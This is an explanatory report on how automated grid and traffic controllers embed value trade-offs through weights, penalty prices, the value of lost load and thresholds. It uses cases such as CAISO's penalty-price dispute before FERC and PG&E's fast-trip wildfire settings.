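# How automated power grids and traffic systems make value choices while they operate

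## Planning, operation and the choices made in each

Power grids and traffic signals are shared public systems run largely by automatic controllers, the devices or software that read measurements and act on the grid or the road. Grid controllers determine moment to moment which power stations produce more, whose solar panels must send out less than they could and, in an emergency, which streets lose power. Traffic controllers determine who moves and who waits at a junction. These outcomes trade safety, cost, speed and fairness against one another, so each reflects somebody's judgement about what matters more, even when nobody is watching. People make some of those judgements years in advance, in plans and public hearings, while others take effect only during operation.

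### How a grid stays in balance

Power stations have to produce electricity at almost the same instant that people use it, because the wires store next to nothing. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether generation matches demand. In North America it is 60 hertz (cycles per second). It rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps keep filling and customers keep draining.

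A sudden drop in frequency usually follows the loss of a large generator, which happens daily. The heavy rotating parts of the remaining generators give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall for the first few seconds. Governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, detect the lower speed and feed in more steam, water or fuel. They stop the fall within about a minute but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Each balancing authority (the organisation responsible for supply and demand in its area) uses software called automatic generation control to do that over the next one to ten minutes. Over the following minutes and hours, operators rebuild the reserves that the event used up.

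Automatic generation control works from a single number, the area control error, which the software recalculates at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections:

area control error = (actual flow out − scheduled flow out) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here B is the area's bias, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz that sets how much help the area must give the rest of the grid. In NERC's worked example, an area is buying 300 megawatts, 310 are flowing in, the frequency is 60.01 hertz and B is −50. The first bracket comes to −10 and the frequency term to −5, and subtracting the second from the first leaves −5. The area should therefore generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is already a little high, because it is taking more from its neighbours than it agreed to. Each area's obligation is proportional to its size, so even this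 routine calculation includes a rule about fair shares, which people set well before any particular disturbance.

The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Automatic switches called relays measure the grid's frequency. When it reaches a preset value, they cut off blocks of customers chosen beforehand, within seconds or fractions of a second.

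### How a signal divides green time

Traffic signals ration the right to cross an intersection. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies* describes signal timing as the distribution of green time among competing movements, and says it must serve pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. In some places, signal timing must also accommodate freight, buses, trains or ambulances.

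The basic unit of signal timing is the phase, which is the green, yellow and all-red time given to one movement, or to several that can safely go together. The cycle is a full round of phases, and the split is each phase's share of it. The offset is the delay between one junction's green and the next one's, which lets a group of cars meet a green light at successive junctions. If a cycle lasts 90 seconds and the yellow and all-red intervals take up 10, only 80 seconds of green remain, so every second given to the main road is taken from the side street or the pedestrian crossing.

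The Federal Highway Administration distinguishes two basic ways to run a traffic signal. A pre-timed signal follows a timetable, usually with different plans for different periods of the day. An actuated signal lengthens or shortens the green according to the traffic its detectors register. It still works within preset limits, and the agency's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* covers many of them, including the shortest green, the longest green and the walk time for pedestrians.

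Some of these numbers are based on little data. FHWA advises engineers to save their traffic counts for busier junctions and to estimate many of the settings at secondary ones, where the minimum green of 8 to 15 seconds usually serves the side street well enough. FHWA accepts that people on these quieter streets will get less accurate timing as a result. Because traffic counts cost money, the budget largely determines which junctions count as secondary.

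### From milliseconds to decades

The timeline of grid decisions taught by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy assistance programme, runs from 20 years before electricity is delivered to 3 seconds before. Protective relays work faster still, in microseconds to milliseconds, according to the trade site Energy Central. Road traffic decisions are also divided by timescale, but into fewer levels.

| Time | On the grid | On the roads |
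|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to a second | Relays isolate faults or shed load | A safety monitor forces flashing lights if two conflicting greens appear |
| Seconds | Governors and automatic generation control adjust output | A green light extends or ends |
| Minutes | Dispatch resets how much each power station produces | Adaptive systems revise splits and offsets |
| Hours to days | Operators schedule which stations will run and which equipment goes out for maintenance | Timing plans change with the hour and the day |
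| Years to decades | Utilities and regulators plan and approve power stations and lines | Authorities plan roads, bus lanes and signal programmes |

Engineers have long solved these problems separately, for simplicity. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio point out that renewable generation is shrinking the gaps between the problems' timescales. They propose setting generator output, which operators update every few minutes, jointly with the control that steadies the grid over seconds.

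Most of the public process takes place during planning. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe traditional electric utilities as monopolies with geographic franchises. Their customers cannot switch to a competitor, so a regulator stands in for competition. In many US states a utility must file a resource plan, which forecasts demand a decade or two ahead and sets out the power stations, lines and efficiency programmes that will meet it. The state commission takes comments on the plan and may hold hearings. To change its prices, a utility brings a rate case, which resembles a trial. Consumer advocates and other parties can file testimony and cross-examine the company's witnesses, and the commission issues a written order that a court can review. For roads, federal law requires regional planning bodies to keep a transport plan that looks at least 20 years ahead and to give the public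 a chance to comment on it.

Planning documents are long, and the process favours parties who can pay for lawyers and experts. But it creates a record, identifies who makes the decision, and sets a date before which an objection can still change something.

The fastest automated decisions, such as opening a relay on the grid, are made without a hearing. An engineering standard, a settings file and an operating procedure usually govern them, and an inquiry follows if something goes badly wrong. Some utilities in fire-prone areas now set lines to cut out within about a tenth of a second of a fault, accepting more blackouts to prevent fires. Traffic signal timing is a little more open to public influence, but only informally, and for people who notice a problem and know whom to contact. FHWA notes that a single junction may be retimed after a citizen's complaint or a staff member's observation.

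### Alignment, and whose values

In this report, "alignment" means that a system's behaviour matches the values of the people it affects. AI research often defines the term more narrowly, to mean that a system does what its developers or users intend, but most of the people affected by grids and road systems are neither. A traffic signal can minimise average delay exactly as its engineers specified and still be badly aligned with the values of pedestrians.

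The wider definition is hard to apply because the affected people disagree. Under curtailment, a utility orders a household with solar panels to send less power to the grid than it could. The household loses income, but its neighbours may get steadier voltage. A driver passing through town and a parent with a pushchair want different things from the same 90-second signal cycle. The controller has no single set of values to match, so alignment is partly a question of whose values count and who has the authority to decide.

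Technical accounts of trustworthy systems tend not to address who sets a system's operating bounds or who finds them acceptable. For example, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as trustworthy to the extent that it can withstand and recover from disturbances while staying within acceptable operating bounds. This is a sensible engineering requirement, but it leaves both questions open.

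### Four kinds of controller

Much of the automation that runs grids and roads today is conventional, but the type matters. A fixed-rule controller follows rules written by engineers, such as opening a particular switch if the frequency falls below a set value. Pre-timed traffic signals and ordinary actuated ones are also fixed-rule controllers. Anyone with access to the settings can tell what the device will do.

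An optimiser searches for the best available action according to a formula. Many grids use one for real-time dispatch. According to lecture slides from Caltech, the calculation sets how much each power station produces and the price of electricity at each location, and it maximises social welfare. "Social welfare" is an economist's term for benefits minus costs, totalled across everyone and measured in money. This is a contestable view of the public good, because the total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses.

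A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Engineers might let software try millions of signal timings in a simulated city and reward it whenever queues shrink. They choose the reward and the simulation but do not write the resulting rule, and they usually cannot identify it by reading the finished program.

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out. Al-Refai and colleagues describe its operation as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and starts again. Traditional automation chooses among actions that engineers anticipated, whereas an agent can compose new sequences of actions. The agent can also make an early mistake and base later steps on it. Real installations mix the four types, and a language-model agent may well call an optimiser whose results then go to equipment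 with fixed-rule protection.

### The move from planning to operation

The central claim about all these systems is that value choices are moving from design time to operating time. A design-time choice is a value choice that people settle before a system runs, in a plan, a rule, a setting or a training objective. An operating-time choice is one whose outcome for particular people is settled while the system runs.

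At a hypothetical junction with a pre-timed plan, an engineer gives the side street 15 seconds of green in every 90. A resident who thinks this is unfair can time the lights and complain to the council. The city then installs an optimiser that minimises total vehicle delay. One Friday evening, forty cars arrive on the main road for every one on the side street, and the optimiser cuts the side street's green to its minimum for two hours. Neither the council nor an engineer chose that outcome for that evening, but somebody had decided months earlier to count vehicles rather than people. One could fairly argue that the choice is still made at the design stage and is only harder to see. It is disputed whether discretion has moved into the machine or only passed from planners to whoever sets its parameters.

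### Where AI stands in late 2026

No one, including regulators, has a full count of how much AI the utilities use. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory, saying that the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". Known uses in New York include customer service, equipment inspection, and drone images that show where trees threaten power lines.

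Forecasting is the most established use. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting a Google weather model to predict demand. Its finance chief told Utility Dive and other journalists that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists setting maintenance priorities as another use, and reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider adoption. Planners are getting similar tools. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for studies of how new plants and large customers can connect.

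AI in control rooms mostly advises operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives its operators recommendations in critical moments. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, has built a language-model tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and now suggests basic actions. Its planning assistant goes further by assigning a group of agents to work on simulations after an engineer approves the scope. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools for grid operations and real-time operator support.

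The most advanced case in daily use is at the California grid operator, CAISO, where language-model agents review requests to take power stations and lines out of service for work. Khuhro, writing for the company that built the system, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Human reviewers keep final authority, but with roughly 3,000 outages active at any time, the agents' flags are bound to affect which ones the reviewers examine closely. The agents' advice can therefore carry a value choice even though they don't control the grid.

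Utilities describe direct control less often, and the clearest examples are trials on the customer's side of the meter. In a British test reported by Utility Dive, software from Emerald AI cut an AI computing load by more than a third in under a minute while protecting the most important work. The utility sends the request, and the software acts within limits that the utility and the data centre agreed beforehand. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing its own trial, insists on also controlling the breaker that can disconnect the data centre entirely.

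The line between advice and control is less clear on the roads. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) lists signal timing, traffic diversions and variable tolls among the uses of AI in traffic management. The list doesn't show how many junctions run on a trained model. Systems called "AI traffic lights" may be adaptive signal control, which adjusts timing to measured traffic and which cities have run on conventional optimisation since the 1970s. Both kinds of system change the lights directly, without anyone approving the change first.

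## How a trade-off is written into a controller

Engineers can write a value choice into a controller as a weight, a hard limit, a penalty price, a threshold or a priority list. Most working controllers combine several of these. The differences between these methods matter most when there is not enough power or green time to meet demand.

A weight sets how much one goal counts against another. If a traffic optimiser gives a minute of bus delay ten times the weight of a minute of car delay, it will hold nine cars for a minute to spare one bus the same wait, but it won't hold eleven. A hard limit rules an action out altogether. The minimum walk time at a crossing is a hard limit, so the controller can't shorten it however many cars are waiting. But the limit doesn't help a pedestrian who needs two seconds more than the minimum.

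When no available action satisfies every hard limit, the optimiser returns no answer. Engineers therefore let it break some limits, each with a penalty known as the penalty price. The optimiser breaks the limits with the lowest penalty prices first.

Fixed-rule controllers rely more on thresholds and priority lists. A threshold is the value at which a rule takes effect, such as the frequency at which relays start shedding load. Engineers who set that frequency higher accept more blackouts, some in events the grid might have survived, in return for a smaller chance of a wider collapse. A priority list, such as a utility's disconnection list, ranks customers or transactions, and the controller starts cutting at the bottom. The list doesn't specify how much loss to one group would outweigh a loss to another, so the controller cuts off the lowest group completely before it moves to the next.

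### The general formula

Weights, hard limits and penalty prices fit into a single formula:

minimise Σ wᵢ × hᵢ(x) + Σ pₖ × sₖ, with x chosen from X

Here x stands for the controller's actions, such as how many megawatts to cut on each feeder (a line that carries power to a district). The harm those actions do to group i is hᵢ(x), and wᵢ is the weight on that harm. The amount by which the actions break limit k is sₖ, which is zero if they stay within it, and pₖ is the penalty for each unit of the breach. X is the set of actions that the hard limits allow. The first Σ adds up the terms for all the groups, and the second adds up the terms for all the breakable limits.

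Somebody has to decide which groups get a term in the first sum. A group without a term has no weight in the trade-off, like pedestrians at a signal that minimises only vehicle delay. Somebody also has to decide how to measure harm, and whether the tenth hour without power is worse than the first. Developers of learned controllers make the same decisions when they write the training reward.

Penalty prices can imitate a priority list, but the ranking can reverse when one violation is much larger than the other. Suppose breaking limit 1 costs $100 a unit and breaking limit 2 costs $1,000. The optimiser will break limit 1 by nine units to avoid breaking limit 2 by one. If it would have to break limit 1 by eleven units, it will break limit 2 instead. Engineers who want a strict ranking have to set the prices far enough apart to cover every combination of violations that might arise, and they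 can overlook some combinations.

Load shedding is a simple example of the formula on a grid. *Fairly Extreme* (2023), a study of how to share power cuts equitably, gives the standard problem as minimising Σ dᵢ, the total of the cuts dᵢ at every location. The hard limits are that generation must equal the remaining demand and that each power station and line must stay within its capacity. Another version multiplies each cut by a weight for the importance of that location. According to *Fairly Extreme*, power system operators routinely use some variant of these formulas to bring a grid back to normal and to carry out public-safety shutoffs.

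The unweighted version counts every megawatt the same. This looks neutral, but it means that taking 10 megawatts from one town scores as well as taking one megawatt from each of ten towns. Where lines are congested, the layout of the network determines who loses power, and customers at the far end of an overloaded line tend to lose it because cutting them off reduces the load on that line.

### Two feeders and ten megawatts

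Suppose demand is 20 megawatts on feeder A and 30 on feeder B, and the operator must cut 10 megawatts in total, a from A and b from B. An engineer gives the feeders almost equal weights, 1.00 for A and 1.01 for B, and has the optimiser minimise 1.00a + 1.01b. Cutting all 10 megawatts from A gives a total of 10.00, cutting them all from B gives 10.10, and any mixture falls in between. The optimiser therefore puts the whole cut on A, which loses half its supply while B loses nothing. If the engineer then raises A's weight to 1.02, the whole cut moves to B.

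A one per cent difference in weights puts the entire cut on district A, though few people would defend so small a difference as a considered judgement about the two districts. This happens because the costs are linear. The tenth megawatt taken from A adds exactly as much to the total as the first, so sharing the cut with the other district never lowers the total.

Now suppose the engineer minimises a²/20 + b²/30, the sum of each squared cut divided by its feeder's demand. Because the cuts are squared, each further megawatt cut from a feeder adds more to the sum than the last. One more megawatt adds about 2a/20 on A and 2b/30 on B. The sum is smallest when these are equal, since otherwise moving a little of the cut from one feeder to the other would reduce it. That gives cuts of 4 and 6 megawatts, or 20% of each feeder's demand. Doubling A's weight changes the condition to 4a/20 = 2b/30, so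 B's cut becomes three times A's.

| What the optimiser minimises | Cut on A (share of its demand) | Cut on B (share of its demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00a + 1.01b | 10 MW (50%) | 0 |
| 1.02a + 1.01b | 0 | 10 MW (33%) |
| a² + b² | 5 MW (25%) | 5 MW (17%) |
| a²/20 + b²/30 | 4 MW (20%) | 6 MW (20%) |
| 2a²/20 + b²/30 | 2.5 MW (12.5%) | 7.5 MW (25%) |

The choice of formula is as much a value choice as the choice of weights. With the linear formula, unequal weights never split the cut between feeders, so a public debate about weights alone could not produce a compromise. With the last two formulas, changing a weight by one per cent shifts only a few hundredths of a megawatt. "Equal" in the table can mean equal megawatts or equal shares of demand, and the customers on each feeder have reason to prefer a different meaning.

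Other formulas account for history. *Sharing the Load* (2022), which deals with shutting off lines to prevent wildfires, tests a term that shrinks the gap between the locations that have lost the most and the least power. The term counts earlier cuts as well as new ones, so a district that lost power last week is more likely to keep it this week. But the gap depends only on those two extremes, so losses at the locations in between can rise or fall without changing it.

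Sharing outages can also raise the total cost. In a comparison in *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), cutting power to each zone in turn for an hour cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the 360,210 units for the cheapest schedule. Whether equal treatment justifies the increase depends on what the units measure, and the harm of an outage is hard to quantify.

### Putting a price on an outage

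The value of lost load is the usual attempt to put a price on the harm done when customers lose power. It is an estimate in money per unit of energy. If a household would pay £6 to avoid an outage during which it would have used one kilowatt-hour, its value of lost load is £6 per kilowatt-hour, or £6,000 per megawatt-hour. When the controller's formula uses that figure to weight the energy customers go without, it calculates the money lost.

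Reckon, a consultancy that reviewed published estimates of the value of lost load (VOLL) for the British energy regulator, Ofgem, separates three things that researchers measure: what customers would pay to avoid an interruption, what they would accept as compensation for one, and what it actually costs them. These amounts can be quite different for the same household, and Reckon discusses the loose use of the term under the heading "Abuse of the term VOLL".

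Much of the evidence comes from surveys. *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands* (van Benthem, Kreulen and colleagues, 2022), written for the Dutch regulator, uses conjoint analysis, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features at once. A respondent might choose between a short outage on a winter evening and a longer one on a summer morning with a lower bill. Researchers infer from many such choices how much money each feature is worth to people. The Dutch team estimated values for separate sectors and then combined them into one.

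Power cuts harm some customers more than others. A bakery in the middle of a batch loses more than an empty flat, and a person who depends on a breathing machine may be in danger within hours. Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues note in *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions* that newer studies estimate separate values by interruption length, timing and customer type, but most applications still use one constant.

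Using different values for different customers, rather than one value for everyone, can change who benefits from investment. Electricity North West, which runs the local network in north-west England, calculated the net benefit of work on two feeders. With a single value, each project had a net benefit of about £72,000. With values that reflected the customers on each feeder, one project's benefit fell by about 8% to £66,000 and the other's rose by almost 50% to £106,000. This was a planning calculation, and no controller acted on it. But even a much smaller difference would lead an optimiser with linear costs to put every cut on the lower-valued feeder, as in the two-feeder example.

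The main objection is that these numbers favour people with money. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) argues that the value of lost load and similar measures consistently underestimate the harm of outages to disadvantaged communities. Analysts often build the estimates from incomes and property values, so an hour of lost time or a ruined appliance counts for less in a poorer home. Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford, as well as on what they need. A rich household might offer £20 to avoid missing a film, while someone on a low income can offer only £2 to keep their insulin cold.

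A survey in Nepal shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Alberini, Steinbuks and Timilsina found in *How Valuable is the Reliability of Residential Electricity Supply in Low-Income Countries* that households would pay an average of 123 rupees, or $1.11, a month for better supply. Nepal had recently come out of a load-shedding crisis that lasted from 2007 to 2016, so the respondents knew what outages were like. The $1.11 should not be read as the size of the harm without considering incomes, which the researchers included among the factors they analysed.

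One response is to give everyone the same value, as Britain does (Electricity North West, *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report*, 2020). Ovaere and colleagues describe the choice between detailed values and a single one as a trade-off between efficiency and equity. A single value keeps a rich district from getting priority over a poor one because of its wealth, but it also hides differences in need, including those of people who rely on medical equipment.

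Researchers can also try to improve the measurement. In a study for Texas, the consultancy Brattle weighted households' survey responses by income, electricity use and rural or urban location so that the sample matched the population. This prevents wealthier respondents from dominating the average, but each poorer household's answer still reflects its own budget. Asking households how much compensation they would accept, instead of how much they would pay, removes the limit set by their budget. But poorer people may still accept less, because each pound matters more to them.

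Economists argue that a grid should minimise total losses and leave fairness to taxes, benefits or compensation. This is reasonable if somebody pays the compensation. Otherwise, customers on the low-valued feeder lose power and get nothing in return. Analysts could instead adjust each answer for income before using it. This is more direct, but someone with the authority to do so would have to choose the size of the adjustment.

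For deciding which homes lose power, a single value for all homes, with separate protection for people at medical risk, seems the most defensible of these options. Differences in households' willingness to pay depend too much on income to justify cutting power to one district before another. Detailed values are easier to justify for businesses, whose losses are mostly financial.

The surveys also ask about short outages, which is a weakness whichever customers' figures are used. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) warns that Ofgem's value therefore misses harms that appear only in longer outages. Multiplying an hourly figure by 72 repeats the linear formula's mistake, because it assumes that an hour on the third day without power is no worse than the first hour.

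### California's penalty prices

The best-documented case of these choices in a live system is the market optimisation software of CAISO, the California grid operator. Buyers and sellers can submit priced bids, or they can submit self-schedules, in which they state a quantity and accept whatever price results. When the priced bids cannot resolve a shortage, the software must cut self-schedules or break a limit, and penalty prices determine which.

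The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees this market. Its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2022) describes how two penalties interacted badly. On 19 August 2020 and again on 9 July 2021, when the market was short of both power and line capacity, the software accepted more imports than two connections with the Pacific Northwest could carry.

In its 2022 filing, CAISO gave day-ahead penalties of $1,600 per megawatt-hour for falling short of supply and $1,250 for overloading the line. Leaving out losses, the software therefore valued one more import at 1,600 − 1,250 = $350, even though the line had no room for it. It would reject a self-scheduled import only if that value fell below −$1,350, so it kept accepting power that could not arrive, and operators had to remove the excess by hand. CAISO raised the line penalty to $3,200, which lowers the value to −$1,600 and makes the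 software reject the import. Its simulations showed that the new settings would have prevented both incidents.

The same kind of addition gave some customers a priority that the market rules did not mention. A wheel-through is power that enters California on one side and leaves on the other, for example on its way from Oregon to Arizona. The software treats it as an import and an export of equal size, so cutting it incurs both penalties, which together exceeded the penalty for cutting supply to Californians. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Further Compliance* (2021) points out that wheel-throughs had this higher priority even though the priority provisions in CAISO's tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves, did not mention them. The penalty prices were in CAISO's business practice manual, an operating document.

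An ordinary export ranked below Californian demand in the day-ahead market, but once accepted there, it outranked Californian demand in real time. During a heatwave, a power station that Californian utilities had paid to be available could therefore support an export while Californians lost power.

### Who comes first when supply is short

On 14 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO ordered two rounds of load shedding of 500 megawatts each, and it ordered about 500 megawatts more the next day. Its market monitor found that large volumes of self-scheduled exports had contributed. The official inquiry also blamed the extreme weather and poor planning. On 5 September, CAISO made an emergency change to its manual, giving high priority only to exports that a further check had found feasible. In April 2021, it asked FERC to approve a broader reordering of priorities.

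Under CAISO's proposal, ordinary exports would rank below Californian demand in real time as well. An export could rank equal to local demand if a power station inside CAISO's area backed it with capacity that no Californian utility had a right to. A wheel-through would rank equal to local demand only if the buyer had a firm power contract for the whole month, had secured firm monthly transmission to CAISO's border, and gave 45 days' notice.

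Utilities elsewhere in the West objected, pointing out that power on its way to Arizona or Nevada would now need firm transmission to the border, while California's own imports did not. They also said that the change came too close to summer for them to find other supplies. Nevada's utility commission told FERC that NV Energy, the state's main utility, had secured only one contract for power from outside CAISO's area, for 250 megawatts. The Public Power Council argued that CAISO should let prices rise in a shortage instead of rationing access. California's utility commission, however, complained that the plan did not protect Californians enough.

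CAISO replied that its customers depend on its grid every day and pay its fixed costs, while short-term traders use it when it suits them. It added that other grid operators set aside transmission capacity for local customers before selling the rest. CAISO reserved none, so it used its penalty prices for the same purpose.

In June 2021 FERC accepted the new priorities. It acknowledged that the conditions were somewhat stricter for wheel-throughs than for California's own imports, but ruled that this was not undue discrimination because local customers, unlike outside customers, rely entirely on CAISO's grid. Arizona's regulator and utilities sought a rehearing. FERC's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing, Denying Clarification, and Dismissing Rehearing Request* (2022) upheld the result, noting that the law requires a proposal to be reasonable, not the best available.

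CAISO had stronger evidence for changing the export rules than the wheel-through rules. Exports had contributed to the blackouts of August 2020. Wheel-throughs had been few, and CAISO based its case on a forecast that they would increase because summer power prices looked much higher in the Southwest than in the Northwest. A forecast can justify a precaution, but people in Arizona and Nevada bore much of the burden of this one.

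Giving two groups equal priority also left open how to divide a shortage between them. CAISO told FERC that penalty prices alone might not produce a proportional split, probably because, as in the two-feeder example, every split scores the same when costs are linear and weights are equal. It therefore added a separate step that divides scarce line capacity in proportion. CAISO also had to choose what the shares would be proportional to. For Californian supply, it used the lower of the amount a supplier offered in real time and the capacity it had committed in advance. The utility PG&E wanted the higher of the two, which would have given Californians a larger share. FERC declined to order the change.

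The new wheel-through rules were temporary, and FERC (2022) later extended them. The longer-term rules that replaced them factored local customers' needs into the calculation of how much transmission capacity was available to others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves CAISO Revisions to Wheeling Through Priority Tariff Provisions* (2023). This moved part of the choice to the planning stage, before any particular shortage.

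The dispute also changed where CAISO had to publish its penalty prices. Powerex, a Canadian power trader, argued that they belonged in the tariff, because CAISO could otherwise undo the approved order by changing them. CAISO called them implementation details and said the tariff would prevail in any conflict. FERC sided with Powerex, finding it "undeniable" that the prices significantly affect conditions of service.

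CAISO added tables of the prices to its tariff. It also proposed a procedure that would let it change the prices for up to 90 days in an emergency before FERC approved the change. It later specified that these changes could not alter the order of priority. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2022) accepted the tables but rejected the procedure, because the earlier order had asked only for the prices. FERC left CAISO free to propose a procedure again in a separate filing, and CAISO removed the rejected one from its tariff in April 2022.

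## Cutting power lines within a tenth of a second to prevent fires

In July 2021 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, set 11,500 miles of its power lines to shut off much faster when something touches them. These fast-trip settings prevent wildfires, but they also cut off homes, schools and hospitals without warning. PG&E does not appear to have asked any public body to approve the settings first.

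A fault occurs when a branch, an animal or a fallen wire gives the current an unintended path. The current surges, and the sparks or hot metal can set dry grass alight. Protective devices normally wait briefly before cutting a whole line, so that a fuse nearer the fault can blow first and leave most customers connected. Fast-trip settings remove most of that wait. The devices then shut off the power within a tenth of a second, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's web page *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*.

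### The settings, the rating and the device

Every outage results from three decisions. Engineers choose how sensitive the devices will be, a fire-risk rating determines which lines use the sensitive setting that day, and the device cuts power to the line when it detects a fault.

PG&E started with a generic setting. Between August and October 2021, it switched to settings engineered for each circuit, the stretch of network that supplies a few hundred to a few thousand customers. In a letter to the commission, *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (Formerly Fast Trip)* (2021), PG&E credited this tuning and better patrols with making the average outage about 25% smaller and 20% shorter. Some of the early disruption therefore came from crude settings and probably added little fire protection.

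PG&E is now testing an even faster setting. The Independent Safety Monitor, a role the consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners fills in support of the commission, describes a 2026 pilot on ten circuits that removes the remaining deliberate delay on the most dangerous days. This shortens the total time to clear a fault from nine cycles of the current to four, or from about 0.15 seconds to 0.07. PG&E expects this to cut the energy of a fault by up to 55%, about what one would expect if the energy is proportional to the fault's duration. The evidence for the pilot is thin, with only 20 ignitions on very dangerous days between 2022 and 2025, 11 of them on lines where the delay exceeded 60 milliseconds, but a small trial is a reasonable way to get more. Because faster trips can also cause more disruption, PG&E is adding sensors and on-call crews on the pilot circuits.

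The Fire Potential Index rates fire risk from R1 (low) to R5 (extreme). PG&E (2021) told the commission that it turns the settings on where it forecasts R3 or above. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) gives the company's reason for choosing R3. PG&E had modelled 2,437 past fires larger than 100 acres, and those at R3 or above accounted for 95% of the acres burned and all of the deaths and destroyed buildings.

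PG&E normally checks the fire-risk rating once a day, and a line then keeps the sensitive setting for 24 hours even if it rains. Until 2025, roughly a third of the circuits, all of them inland, kept the setting for the whole peak season after the first dangerous day. PG&E has since changed its own operating procedures to turn the setting on and off with the fire risk on these circuits, so many of their customers have spent fewer days under it.

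It is unclear how far the rating relies on machine learning. PG&E told the commission that its model outputs the probability that a fire will be small, large or catastrophic, and that the company set the boundaries between ratings by looking at fires from 2008 to 2020. PG&E did not name the method that produces the probability, which could be ordinary statistics or a trained model. PG&E (2026) does report using artificial intelligence to narrow the areas affected by planned shutoffs, in which the company switches lines off ahead of dangerous weather. People chose the rating's boundaries and the rule that R3 turns the settings on, whatever method the rating uses.

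The device that cuts the line is a fixed-rule controller. It measures the current and has no information about the customers, so it cuts a line that supplies someone's ventilator just as it would any other. The sensitivity and the R3 threshold are design-time choices, but which street loses power on a given afternoon is an operating-time outcome that depends on the weather and where a branch falls.

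In 2025, these fast cuts left the average affected customer without power for 137 minutes, because crews normally patrol the line before switching it back on. If a branch is still on the wire, restoring power can start the fire that the settings prevented. Filsinger counted two ignitions of this kind in 2021 and nine in the first half of 2025. In a 2025 trial, PG&E gave crews updated weather readings and let them try restoring power without a patrol if the danger had passed. Crews did this 11 times, and the average customer waited about 21 minutes in nine cases and under five minutes in the other two.

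### The 2021 pilot

PG&E had strong reasons to act quickly. Wildfire liabilities of $30 billion had pushed it into bankruptcy in 2019, and in the summer of 2021 the Dixie fire and several others spread without the usual strong winds or official fire-weather warnings. San Diego Gas & Electric had used similar settings since about 2010 and Southern California Edison since 2018. But as PG&E understood it, those companies used them mainly on days with a fire warning, while PG&E applied its settings to more miles of line and throughout the fire season.

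The pilot began on 28 July. On 25 October, the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, wrote to PG&E's chief executive that the pilot had caused over 500 outages affecting more than 560,000 customers. She accused the company of giving "little forethought" to whether it had calibrated the settings properly, whom it should have warned and how it would protect people with medical needs (CPUC, 2021). Batjer gave PG&E two weeks to answer eleven questions and ordered it to report on the outages every month.

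PG&E admitted that it had turned the settings on without first analysing how they would affect reliability. It explained that it had never used this measure against wildfires before, and admitted that it had not adequately told customers what to expect before the programme began.

The outages were spread very unevenly. By the time of PG&E's reply, about a third of the circuits had had one outage or none, while more than a quarter had had at least five. Pioneer Community Energy's *Consideration of Fast Trip Program Rules in the De-Energization Rulemaking* (2022), a motion filed with the commission that July by a group of community energy agencies and rural counties, put the 2021 total at nearly 600 outages and more than 650,000 customers. One circuit, Camp Evers 2105, lost power 19 times in four months. The motion also cites a state auditor's finding that the average outage lasted 17.5 hours.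 PG&E had told the commission that most were shorter than eight hours, so a minority of very long outages probably pulled up the average.

The motion is also the best evidence on whether anybody approved the pilot. Pioneer and the other parties said that PG&E had filed no formal request for approval. They said the settings had come up only in the company's wildfire plans, where reviewers considered whether the settings prevented fires but not whether the outages were reasonable. These parties wanted new rules, which gave them a motive to stress the lack of approval. But neither Batjer's letter nor PG&E's long reply mentions any approval, and the commission did not contradict the claim when it ruled on the motion. *Joint Parties* (Reardon and Peffer, 2023), a presentation for some of the same agencies, said that California's other two large utilities had also started their programmes without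 formal review.

### Planned shutoffs have rules

The commission's detailed rules for planned shutoffs require utilities to notify customers in advance, support hospitals and other critical facilities, and open centres where people can get help. A shutoff is reasonable only if it avoids more danger than it creates and the utility takes all reasonable steps to reduce the harm. Pioneer and its allies, some of whom represented places that utility fires had burned, argued that a customer who loses power is in much the same position whether a person or a device cut the line, so the same test should apply to fast-trip outages. They did not oppose the fast-trip settings themselves.

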